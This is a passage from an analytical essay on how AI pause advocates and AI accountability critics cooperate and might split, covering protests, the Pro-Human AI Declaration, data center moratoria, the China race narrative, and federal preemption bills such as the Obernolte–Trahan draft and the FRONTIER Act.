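Outside the opinion pages, the groups have been getting along better. Early in 2026 PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, joined other groups in a march of a couple of hundred people past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling the crowd that the groups disagreed about a good deal but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". He overstated their agreement. According to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, the march opposed unregulated use of AI by governments and companies, not AI itself, and one group wanted a tax on large technology companies to pay for mental health programs.

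*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, has the support of larger organizations. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed it, as did the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The teachers' and actors' unions had also joined letters in 2025 against overriding state AI laws. The two groups could easily cooperate against preemption that year because the ten-year moratorium would have blocked state rules on both the most powerful models and hiring software.

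Opposition to AI companies' campaign money has also brought people together. At an event in a Manhattan church, in the district where Alex Bores was running for Congress, organizers combined everyday worries about AI with a pledge for politicians to refuse money from "Big AI". Spitfire News reported that their list of 11 companies included OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic, even though Anthropic has warned about AI.

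Data centers are the most practical common cause. At the People's AI Assembly, Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's data center moratorium. Residents may support such limits because of electricity bills, and pause advocates because frontier developers need computing power. Because their reasons differ, they would accept different deals. If a developer pays for its own power plant and water system, residents may be satisfied, but pause advocates would gain nothing. Moving the project abroad would give residents what they wanted, but could leave pause advocates worse off if inspectors can't reach the new site.

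Bernie Sanders has taken up both sets of concerns, and his critics have treated them as one. In 2026 he called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centers, and that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Within days, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them.

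Even if Chinese accounts spread messages against data centers, Americans who live beside one have their own reasons to object. Kelly cited China to argue against state AI laws, and a year later cited it again to argue against talks with Chinese scientists. This gave accountability critics and pause advocates the same opponent and the same argument to answer.

Some researchers already answer the race story from both sides. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studies catastrophic risks from AI and also helped write the most detailed account of how companies profit from the story. In Shanghai in 2025, Samm Sacks of New America saw how it can do the harm he fears. The White House published an AI plan that begins by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Pause advocates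 need those people, so they have their own reason to help the critics discredit the race story.

### A bill that offers safety rules in exchange

The two groups can most easily unite against a bill that gives neither of them anything. It would be harder for them to stay united against a federal law that set strong safety rules for frontier developers but also overrode state consumer and civil rights laws.

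The terms would tempt someone who fears extinction. Suppose she puts the chance at 10 percent and thinks the law would cut it to 9. In a country of about 340 million people, that reduction would save 3.4 million lives on average, and few state consumer laws could do as much good. An accountability critic who doubts the 10 percent would see only the loss of the state laws, and both would be acting in good faith.

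The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 came fairly close to this bargain. Accountability critics opposed it over its effects on state laws and civil rights, while a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two groups stayed united partly because the draft offered them little, and a stricter one might have divided them.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a similar trade involving people's right to sue. As AI Now describes it, the bill would have let companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to defend themselves in civil lawsuits. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk might accept this if the safety standard were demanding enough, but people harmed by a certified model would find it much harder to win damages.

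The narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would override the state rules that matter most to people worried about catastrophe. This time it was the critics who were tempted to let a bill pass, because they could do so and lose little that they work on. A safety group would have to decide whether the federal duties were better than what states such as Illinois were already passing, and it might need the critics' help to keep the states free to go further.

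Pause advocates have practical reasons to refuse a deal that hurts the critics' interests. A federal duty does little if the agency in charge doesn't enforce it, and states have been quicker than Congress to regulate the most powerful models. A treaty would also need the votes of senators who listen to unions and civil rights groups. But these reasons are strategic, and a good enough offer could outweigh them. If the groups want the alliance to last, it would help to agree before the next bill on which state laws neither will trade away.
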